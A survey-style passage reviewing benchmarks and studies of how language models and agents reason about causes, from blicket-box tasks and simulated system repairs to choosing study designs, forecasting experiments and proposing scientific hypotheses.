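| Either is enough | on | on | on |
| Both are needed | on | off | off |

Putting both objects on the box again would rule nothing out, because every explanation predicts that the box will light. Trying A alone rules out two of the four explanations whether or not the box lights, and trying B alone then leaves only one. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of a test by its information gain. If N explanations are equally likely before a test and N′ remain after it, the gain is log₂(N/N′) bits. In this example, each single-object test gains one bit and repeating the test with both objects gains none.

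With four objects, there are 32 possible explanations, each combining a rule with a set of blickets. Suppose A and B are the blickets and someone tries each object alone. If either blicket is enough to light the box, A and B light it, C and D do not, and only one explanation is left. If both are needed together, the box stays dark all four times. Any two, three or four of the objects might then be necessary together, which leaves 11 explanations.

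When the box needs both A and B to light up, starting with all four objects and removing one at a time works better. The light goes out without A or without B and stays on without C or without D, which again leaves only one explanation. Joint causes are therefore no harder to find in principle, but finding them takes longer for anyone who starts with single objects.

Children seem not to favour either of two rules for activating a virtual box, one requiring two objects called blickets and the other requiring only one. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) reports that they took an average of 12.45 actions under the first rule and 12.39 under the second. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) proposes the same kind of box as a test for machines. In early tests, according to *Separable Pathways for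 Causal Reasoning* (2026), agents trained by reward or imitation learned the arrangements they had practised but failed on new ones, and the language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the causal structure from observations.

### Language models and adults at the box

GX-Chen and colleagues turned the task into a text game with two blickets among four or eight objects. At each step, a model could put one object on the box or take one off. After at most 32 steps, it had to identify the blickets. A program that always made the most informative move succeeded every time, whether one blicket was enough to turn on the box or both were needed. The language models, which included GPT-4o and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse when both blickets were needed. At times, some explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

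The researchers then gave the models a record of the tests chosen by the most informative program, so that the models only had to interpret the results. Every model improved on games with joint causes, which shows that some of the earlier errors came from choosing tests poorly. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, so the others also misread good evidence. Most of the models tended to assume that any one blicket is enough to activate the box, even when earlier evidence about the box suggested otherwise. Adults have the same tendency, while four-year-olds follow the evidence.

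One remedy that worked well was to have a model write up to 96 different explanations as short programs, then choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough explanations to start from, the model did equally well under both rules. Without a method like this, a model may keep running tests that it predicts will confirm its guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this habit in an enlarged blicket task by comparing how many tests go against a model's current guess with how many fit it.

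Newer models are better at the basic game. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults and six language models test any combination of four objects. Two of the objects were blickets, though the study used another invented name for them. The table gives the share who identified both the blickets and the rule, and the average number of tests in successful games with joint causes.

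| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Tests when successful (both needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 46% | 4% | 12.0 (one game) |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers on joint causes. However, they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult and needed about as many tests. Its score is imprecise because each model played only 24 games per rule, four on each of six arrangements.

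Joint causes were harder for adults and for every model. Over all games, adults ran 9.6 tests on average when the box needed both objects and 6.4 when either was enough. Most began with single objects and only gradually moved to pairs, while the top performers quickly turned to larger combinations.

When causes acted jointly, 69% of people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% succeeded. So choosing tests helped only when people saw the results of the tests they chose.

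### Repairing a system with 25 controls

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task closer to an engineer's job than the blicket box, which has few candidate causes and gives the same result every time. The output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and the agent has to find out why and recommend a fix. Each system runs on a hidden causal model with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals.

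A few of the controls, called levers, act on the real cause of the loss. Others relieve a symptom, do harm or have no effect. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses does not help. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench, a test of 324 tasks that similarly uses altered laws of physics so that agents cannot answer from memory.

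In one greenhouse, the watering system runs about 12.1 times a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The low rate causes a hidden nutrient shortage, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Dead leaf tissue is a measurable marker of the problem. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Soil moisture and leaf temperature are decoys that vary with yield only because planting date affects all three. Correcting the watering rate raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

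The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. In each turn, it can do one of four things:

- measure signals and settings on 400 units as they currently run;
- set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 units;
- run Python code on the data so far;
- give its final answer.

It sees only the latest result and its own notes from the previous turn, although its code can still use the earlier data.

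Chen and colleagues score both the fix and the explanation. Let U(a) be the true average output under fix a, U(∅) the output with no fix, and a* the best fix that a thorough search can find. The benefit of fix a is

B(a) = max(0, (U(a) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅))),

and the fix passes if B(a) is at least 0.9. If yield is the true objective in the greenhouse, the recommended fix must raise it to at least 1,005 grams. The explanation has to name a marker of the hidden cause, list the decoys and give the direction in which each lever works. It passes with an average mark of at least 0.8. When there is only one lever, a wrong marker is enough to fail, because the average of 0, 1 and 1 is 0.67. The agent's answer is accepted only if both parts pass.

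On a set of 54 systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. The share of fixes that worked was higher, because agents often recommended a good fix with a faulty explanation. The next table shows that share for each of the nine causal structures. The figures for the GPT-6 models come from only six systems per structure, and those for Opus 5.5 from 60.

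| Difficulty | Correct response | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | Act further upstream | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| A selection process has filtered the records | Compare interventions | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| The correlation points the wrong way | Move the lever against it | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | Find it and its dose | 83% | 61% | 65% |
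| A control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | Ignore it | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Too much is as bad as too little | Search for the dose | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly together | Combine them | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes | Fix both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treat by subgroup and fix a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

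The two controls that work together are like the two objects needed to activate some blicket boxes. Opus 5.5 almost never found the combination, while the GPT-6 models often did.

In the last two rows, the system has two separate causes to fix, and no model fixed both in more than 6% of cases. If each cause accounts for half the loss, fixing one gives B = 0.5, far short of 0.9. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both. In three runs, Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroups but left out the fix for the other cause. The agents may have concluded from the first clear improvement that they had solved the problem.

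### A short script does nearly as well

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a script that measures one batch, ranks every setting by its correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. The script fixed 51% of the 54 systems, against an average of 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best agent. On the full set of 540 systems, the script fixed 52.8% and Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. A version of the script that used the PC algorithm to choose which settings to test fixed 46% of the 54 systems, and setting controls at random fixed 13%.

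A script that starts from correlations can do so well because the correlations only determine what it tests first. Since it tries both directions and goes by the results, a misleading correlation may waste a few experiments without leading to a wrong answer. But the script gives no good explanation, and it fixed none of the systems in the last two rows of the table. It also keeps all its data in memory, whereas the agents have to rely on notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra its whole history, it fixed 65%.

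Strong agents did much better when someone else had specified the question. In a separate part of ACED, agents had up to four turns to collect data and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% correctly with at least one agent design. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of them, although it repaired almost none of the failing systems.

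On harder questions, which asked for every cause of a variable or for a treatment that meets certain conditions, Opus 5.5 reached 94%. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 41% and 77% depending on how its agent was organised. That spread suggests that the four-turn limit and the format lowered its scores more than any inability to reason about causes did.

### Where the repairs failed

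The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final answer, so Chen and colleagues could check how far each attempt got. The table shows the share of first-run attempts that reached each stage.

| | Tested a lever on its own | And in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended one | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
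| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35% | 31% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the 12 models tested | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

Agents that had tested a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they seldom failed to recognise success. The weaker models often never isolated a control that affected the outcome. The GPT-6 models nearly always did, but in at least half their attempts they found no working fix, usually because they lacked the right dose or a second control. Agents had 15 experiments to search 25 controls and many possible doses, so these failures look more like a problem of search than a misunderstanding of causes.

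Opus 5.5 more often failed to test a lever in the direction that helps. When the correlation suggests the wrong direction, this may be a causal error in which the agent inferred an action's effect from an association. But the record would look the same if the agent had planned to try the other direction later and run out of experiments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their trace to distinguish errors in causal reasoning from errors in statistics or search.

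Changing one condition at a time gives better evidence. Researchers reran some models with their full history available to find out how many failures came from lost notes.

| | Working fixes, notes only | Working fixes, full history | Accepted, notes only | Accepted, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 65% | 41% | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 52% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 52% | 17% | 19% |
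| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% | 26% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 33% | 4% | 19% |

These results come from single runs, and results vary between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol was accepted in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems in three ordinary runs. Still, GPT-6 Astra's 56% is higher than any of its ordinary runs (41%, 48% and 39%), so lost notes probably caused some of its failures. Keeping its full history helped Opus 5.5 find fixes but hardly raised the share it also explained, so lost notes do not account for its poor explanations. Doubling its experiments to 30 helped more, raising acceptance from 17% to 30%, apparently because it had lacked some of the evidence it needed, for example to tell decoys from causes.

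ACED may underestimate what these agents could do in a real greenhouse, where knowledge of plants would narrow the search. In ACED, an agent wastes experiments if it sensibly starts with what a gardener would try.

### Holding the other causes fixed

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) more directly separates choosing experiments from interpreting them. The agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome Y among variables with meaningless names. It has a fixed budget for observations and for experiments that compare two settings of any variables it chooses.

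The difficulty is telling direct causes from indirect ones. Suppose that raising A by 1 raises B by 2, and raising B by 1 raises Y by 3. Raising A by 1 will then raise Y by 6, although A has no direct effect on Y. In what Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment, the agent holds B fixed while it changes A, and Y stays the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a ready-made set of experiments for each of 15 causal models. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 cases when the experiments were controlled, but in only 9 when they left the other variables free. It could have run more experiments in either condition. In another test, it received the causal graph and only had to measure the effects, but it ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 attempts.

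Across 3,779 attempts by 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to the design of experiments and the rest to inference. That figure depends partly on how they classify errors. They attribute each error to the earliest step that went wrong, so a model that never tested a variable cannot count as having misread the evidence about it. They also count a variable as untested if the model studied it only by regression on observations, although a suitable regression can give the right answer because the causal models being studied have no hidden variables.

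Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 78% but did not improve the agent's experiments, in which it still almost never held the other variables fixed. Limiting how many cases the agent could buy at once did improve them. It raised the share of attempts with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and the share of correct answers from 21% to 64%. A written five-step procedure also got three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted. With it, they scored 87%, 73% and 40%.

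GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in all 15 problems in a fixed set without such help. A standard statistical procedure, which tests each candidate with the others held fixed, succeeded in 299 of 300 trials with the same budget. When the variables are listed and nothing is hidden, as in this task, the best model is now about as reliable as the statistical procedure. Other recent models are less reliable, and larger models are not always better. On a harder set, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36%.

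Agents also commonly stop too early. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents study a crystal whose properties depend on one another, then predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations. Successful and failed attempts both left about half the experiments unused, but in most failed attempts the agent's final hypothesis contradicted its own data. Having agents check their hypothesis against the data once before answering raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

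On CausaLab problems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time when it could only observe, but its causal graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could also experiment, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score rose to 0.80. The agent can predict well with a poor graph because it sees all the other properties of the second crystal and so needs only the equation for frequency. How the other properties affect one another makes no difference to this prediction, though it would matter if someone then altered one of them.

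### Games with no list of variables

In all these tests, researchers listed the objects, controls or properties in advance. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer to an open-ended domain. It consists of small visual games with no stated rules or goals, so the agent has to find out which things matter and how they work.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores an agent on how few actions it takes compared with a skilled person, including exploratory actions. In its example, a level takes the person 10 actions and the agent 100, so the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that tries things at random will therefore score close to zero even if it eventually wins.

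ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with software from OpenAI. The later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a similar adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores is consistent with ACED's finding about lost notes, but the scores alone do not show which feature of the software caused it.

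These results are the best evidence so far that a language model can choose its own variables. In one game, GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded the position of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and listed which control did what. Nobody had told the model that the game contained a hub or that length mattered. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes this as the kind of explicit world model he has long argued AI needs, but says nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are harder to verify.

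It is also unclear how much GPT-6 Astra relies on its notes. A researcher could test this by changing one entry, such as the length of a mechanism, and checking whether the model's next moves fit the altered length or the one on the screen.

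## Causal questions from research, policy and engineering, 2024 to 2026

The ARC-AGI-3 games do not list the variables, but an agent finds out whether it has won. Research and policy questions often lack even that feedback. Someone who asks whether a training scheme raised wages has to decide what to measure and whom to compare, and may never learn the true effect. Researchers who test AI systems on such questions therefore check the answers against a published study, a simulation or an experiment whose results the system could not have seen.

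### Choosing a method and the variables

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on 15 traps in data analysis, including Simpson's paradox. Each question has five versions. The easiest names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 43% of the marks on average when it could write code. It scored 57% on the easiest versions and 33% on the hardest. Some of that drop may come from the marking, because the easy versions also spell out what a full answer should include.

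In a separate test, three models, all now old, analysed invented data about a drink. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink healthy whenever it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful whenever it was named "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it healthy in all four combinations of name and data, so it did not follow the data either. An analyst may reasonably suspect at first that a drink called "UltraSugar" is harmful, but should change their mind when the data clearly show otherwise.

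*CauSciBench*, a test that Acharya, Zhang and colleagues presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, uses more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and simulations. One question is how education affects earnings, based on a 1976 survey of young men. People who stay in school longer may also differ in ability or family background, which would confound a direct comparison. The original study, by the economist David Card, used the presence of a four-year college in each man's county as an instrument. Its estimate implies that an extra year of schooling raises wages by about 14%.

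The instrument is one of several columns in the data, labeled "nearc4". To pick it, a model has to assume that a nearby college affects earnings only by affecting schooling, which nothing in the data shows. Models often defaulted to ordinary regression instead, which controls for the other recorded columns but cannot correct for unrecorded ability. The next table gives scores out of 100 on the published studies.

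| | Method | Treatment | Outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18 | 84 | 93 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 78 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 79 | 95 | 55 |
| o3 | 65 | 83 | 95 | 52 |

The models usually found the outcome, since it tends to be named in the question. They had much more trouble with the controls, the variables to adjust for. GPT-5-mini's average score for choosing a method was 54 on published studies but 82 on both textbook and simulated questions. Acharya and colleagues point to the larger number of variables in real data, the extra preparation the data need and the more complicated study designs. Memory of famous textbook datasets cannot explain the gap, because the simulated questions were new and no harder.

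### What a full specification contains

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the plan of an analysis separately from the number it produces. Its 174 questions come from 73 research papers and three textbooks. The system being tested receives each question with a data file and a description of the columns.

One question is whether voting is habit-forming, and specifically how voting in a city election in November 2007 affected the chance of voting in a primary the following January. Before the November election, researchers sent mailings to randomly chosen households, encouraging people to vote. Comparing people who voted in November with people who did not would be misleading, because interest in politics affects both votes.

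Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people who got no mailing voted in November and 20% voted in January. Among those who got one, 35% voted in November and 21% in January. The mailing therefore brought in 5 extra voters per 100 people in November and 1 in January. If it could affect the January vote only through the November vote, then

effect of voting in November = (21% − 20%) / (35% − 30%) = 20 percentage points.

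The direct comparison could easily give twice that. If half of the November voters without a mailing voted again in January, and 7% of the non-voters turned out, the difference would be 43 points.

A full specification has to get all of the following right.

| Part | Correct entry | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Instrumental variable | Randomised trial, because the mailings were random |
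| Instrument | The mailing | None |
| Treatment | Voting in November | The mailing, which gives an effect of 1 point |
| Outcome | Voting in January | Voting in November |
| Quantity | Average effect on people whose November vote depended on the mailing | Average effect on everyone |
| Controls | Any variable needed for a fair comparison | A variable that the November vote affects |

The question reveals part of this by referring to people whose turnout changed because of the study's "experimental encouragement". A policy-maker would be more likely to ask whether voting is a habit.

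GPT-5.3 named the right strategy for 81% of the questions, but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the details of research design are the difficult part. The individual errors are somewhat more informative about the model than the totals.

Of the 33 wrong strategies, 24 came from a single dataset about home visits to infants. GPT-5.3 treated it as a randomised trial, but the answer key required adjusting for 25 characteristics of the infants and their mothers. The original programme did assign infants at random, but a researcher later made the data non-random by removing some of the treated children. The model may have remembered the programme and missed this change. Sawarni and colleagues instead suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. On the other 150 questions, GPT-5.3 named the right strategy 94% of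 the time.

Another 28 errors concern the name for the effect estimated in a regression discontinuity study. Such a study compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and barely lost an election. GPT-5.3 called the effect a local average treatment effect, as many statisticians do, but the answer key uses "conditional average treatment effect". If those 28 specifications were otherwise correct, accepting the model's term would raise the share of fully correct specifications from 38% to 54%.

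Other errors were substantive. In 42 cases the model left out necessary controls. In a study of whether having more sisters changes men's views on gender roles, it found the right treatment and outcome. However, it also missed the instrument, the sex of the next-younger sibling. This instrument makes a fair comparison possible because the sex of the next child is close to random, while parents can decide how many children to have.

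Even so, 83% of GPT-5.3's estimates fell within the confidence interval of the reference answer, and only two showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. An incomplete specification can still produce a usable estimate if the missing controls matter little, but they may matter more in the next study.

### Designing a study before there are data

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is based on 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms and medical insurance. The model receives a description of the policy, its setting and the aim of the research. It gets no causal graph and no data file, whose columns would narrow the choice of variables. It has to propose a method, the variables, the groups to compare and the assumptions. To limit how much models can rely on recall, the main test uses only the 74 studies published in 2025.

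The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.58 out of 1 overall and chose the published study's method 49% of the time. No model without extra help chose it more than 54% of the time. Always choosing difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome where a policy applied with the change elsewhere, would have been right 57% of the time, because 42 of the 74 studies used it.

This is a poor result, but it is unclear how much of it reflects bad study design. Several methods may suit the same policy, but the answer key accepts only the one the published researchers used. Their choice also depended on which records they could get, and a description of the policy may not reveal that. A fairer test would ask experts who had not seen the original paper whether the proposed study would work.

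Shi and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.67 by dividing the task among separate agents that proposed a theory, chose a method, tried it on simulated data and criticised the result. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that starts from a dataset, chooses its method by following a decision tree and tests the assumptions before it calculates anything.

### Recognising that the data cannot answer

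In all these tests, the expected answer is a design or an estimate. Sometimes the right answer is that the available data do not settle the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes such questions in a test with simulated data and newly written stories.

In one story, some farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and the question is how irrigation affects soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both whether a farmer irrigates and how much soil is lost, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrument. Suppose that a third of farmers always irrigate, a third never do, and a third irrigate only with the subsidy. Comparing farms with and without the subsidy can then show the effect of irrigation only for the last third. The average effect across all farms remains unknown without a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere.

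All 12 models recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed much more in judging whether that graph and the data were enough to answer the question. On the harder of two exams, GPT-6 Astra passed 90% of the items with a simple right or wrong answer, including those where the model should decline to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85%, and the weakest model 47%. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be calculated when it could not, usually because the story contained an instrumental variable. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

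The models were also overconfident, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the interval had the right centre but was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at deciding which questions could be answered from the data, also had this problem when the measurements were very noisy.

### Forecasting experiments that nobody has reported

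Researchers can ask a model to predict an experiment's result before it is published, so that the test doesn't rely on a published answer. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to the materials in survey experiments. In a typical survey experiment, different groups see different messages, and researchers compare their opinions afterwards. The predicted effect is the difference between two groups' average simulated responses. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

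The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* and covers 469 effects from 70 experiments with 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions remained highly correlated with the results of the many studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended, so the model could not have been recalling those results. This is good evidence that a model trained on text can predict the effects of some new interventions.

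Predictions can correlate highly with measured effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 3, 6 and 9 points and a model predicts 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects, so its forecasts are more useful for choosing which message to test than for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost. In 15 "megastudies", each comparing many treatments, the correlations were lower, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

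Other studies have found much the same strengths and limits:

- Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, used a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.
- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, moved from surveys to experiments on behaviour in everyday settings. *Simulating Public Opinion* puts the accuracy at about 78% over 319 published experiments, and lower for studies about gender or outside the West.
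- Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 take part in 154 psychology experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

The result on interactions resembles the trouble agents had with causes that work only together, although interactions are also harder to reproduce with people. The last two studies also used published experiments, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of the results.

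A simulation can predict a policy message's effect even when its individual answers are inaccurate. If it overstates support for the policy by 20 points in both the treatment and control groups, the error cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. But if nearly everyone in both simulated groups agrees, there is little room for an effect to appear. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated respondents are sometimes nearly unanimous, and that they exaggerate differences between demographic groups. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta 2026) reports that "digital twins" do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they imitate. So a forecast may be right about the average effect but still predict poorly who will respond.

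The statistician Ben Recht is sceptical of simulated respondents. His *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026) distinguishes forecasting, which may use any model that works, from measurement, which has to be tied to something that exists. By that standard, the simulated answers are not evidence of what people think, and the forecasts need checking against real experiments.

Accurate forecasts also don't show how the model produced them. The model may have inferred how a message would affect a reader, or it may have learned which kinds of message tend to have large effects. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for entirely new studies were 36% better aligned with the distribution of responses. Past experiments therefore contain patterns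 that carry over to new ones. A forecaster can legitimately use those patterns, but they are likely to be least reliable for an intervention unlike any that researchers have tried.

### Finding what caused a failure

In 2025, Junjielong Xu and colleagues introduced OpenRCA, a test based on 335 failures in three large software systems. The agent receives the system's logs and measurements and has to identify which component failed, when and why. The symptoms may appear far from the cause. For example, a full disk can slow a database, and the resulting payment delays can make a website return errors. The website may then produce the most alarming records even though nothing is wrong with it.

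Claude 3.5, the best model in the original study, solved 11% of the cases using an agent designed for the task. Current models are much stronger, so this score is mainly a baseline. The test also resembles only part of an engineer's work, since the agent cannot restart a component or undo a change to see whether the errors stop. Agents could run such experiments in ACED's simulated repairs, but the system was artificial.

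Similar tests measure whether a model can identify the step that made a team of AI agents fail at a task. Zhao and colleagues describe a dataset called Who&When, in which people read the records and marked the agent and step responsible. A later dataset, AgenTracer, needs no human judges. It is built by replaying a failed attempt with something changed, or by planting a fault in a successful one. If correcting a step makes the replay succeed, this is direct evidence that the step mattered, whereas a person reading the record has to guess. Zhao and colleagues note that few tests use clinical or legal records, and that the agent records come mostly from simple tasks.

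### Hypotheses that a laboratory confirmed

An AI system can also contribute to research by proposing a cause that scientists then test. In 2025, Ali Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of language-model agents that search the literature and analyse data. Asked to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed helping a layer of retinal cells to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. Researchers tested the drugs on cells in a laboratory. After analysing the results, Robin suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, and the researchers confirmed that cells treated with it cleared more debris.

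Robin chose the mechanism, the drugs and the follow-up experiment, while people chose the disease, built the system and did the laboratory work. The experiments confirmed that the drug increases the clearing of debris, which is one link in the proposed chain. They did not show that clearing more debris preserves sight, which would take a trial in patients.

In another case from 2025, José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London asked Google's "AI co-scientist" how certain pieces of DNA, which travel in virus-like shells, had spread to many species of bacteria. The system's leading hypothesis was that the shells attach to tails from different viruses, which let the DNA enter different bacteria. Penadés's team had already confirmed this in experiments but had not yet published it.

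The system could not have copied the answer, but it had a good deal of help. The researchers chose the question and supplied the background, and they had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to infer that tails from several kinds of virus would explain the range of species. The hypothesis still has value, since scientists make many discoveries by combining known facts in this way. But the case cannot show how the system would do in a field where the related facts were missing.

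Successes that reach the news are also a selected sample. A system that proposes a hundred mechanisms may have one confirmed by luck or because the idea was obvious to specialists. Judging the system requires knowing how many of its proposals failed and how often specialists with the same papers and time would have proposed the successful mechanism.

In tests with invented systems, agents cannot rely on the published literature. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* describes CausalGame, in which agents investigate simulated situations. In one, an agent has to find out why some drones survive. The agent carried out the steps of research but rarely found the reason, and usually did not win the game. As with ACED, this result may understate what an agent could do in a familiar field. A good way to separate the ability to discover causes from the ability to use existing knowledge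 would be to give the same agent matched problems, one with real mechanisms and one with altered mechanisms under the same names.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. Causal questions are a good place to look for this gap because a program can check the calculation of an effect but not whether someone has thought of every important confounder.

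Some results fit this view. In CauSciBench, GPT-4o-mini scored 18 for choosing a method and o3 scored 65, but both scored close to 50 for choosing controls. Choosing controls is the more open-ended task because there are many more possible controls than standard methods. But researchers often disagree about controls. If two experts would match each other's choices only 60% of the time, a score of 52 may be close to the highest one could expect.

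There is also evidence against a widening gap. To succeed at ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to discover the goals and the relevant variables, though the games could confirm that it had won. GPT-3.5's forecasts of the results of Lippert and colleagues' experiment were almost useless, while those of its successor, GPT-4, were about as good as the experts'. Nobody could check those forecasts until people had taken part in the experiment.

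*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied a language model to the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. The model flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 articles or their appendices. For 923 articles, it also developed a new analysis that fitted the article's aims. Deciding what to add to a study is an open-ended task, and success across hundreds of articles is unlikely to be luck. However, each new analysis kept the original assumptions, so the economists had already done the part that was hardest for models in CausalReasoningBenchmark.

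On present evidence, models are less reliable at designing a causal study than at carrying one out, but none of this evidence measures whether the gap is growing. Measuring that would require giving successive models the same two sets of questions, one with checkable answers and one that experts mark without knowing who wrote the answers. The published scores for open-ended study design also come mostly from models that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have since overtaken.
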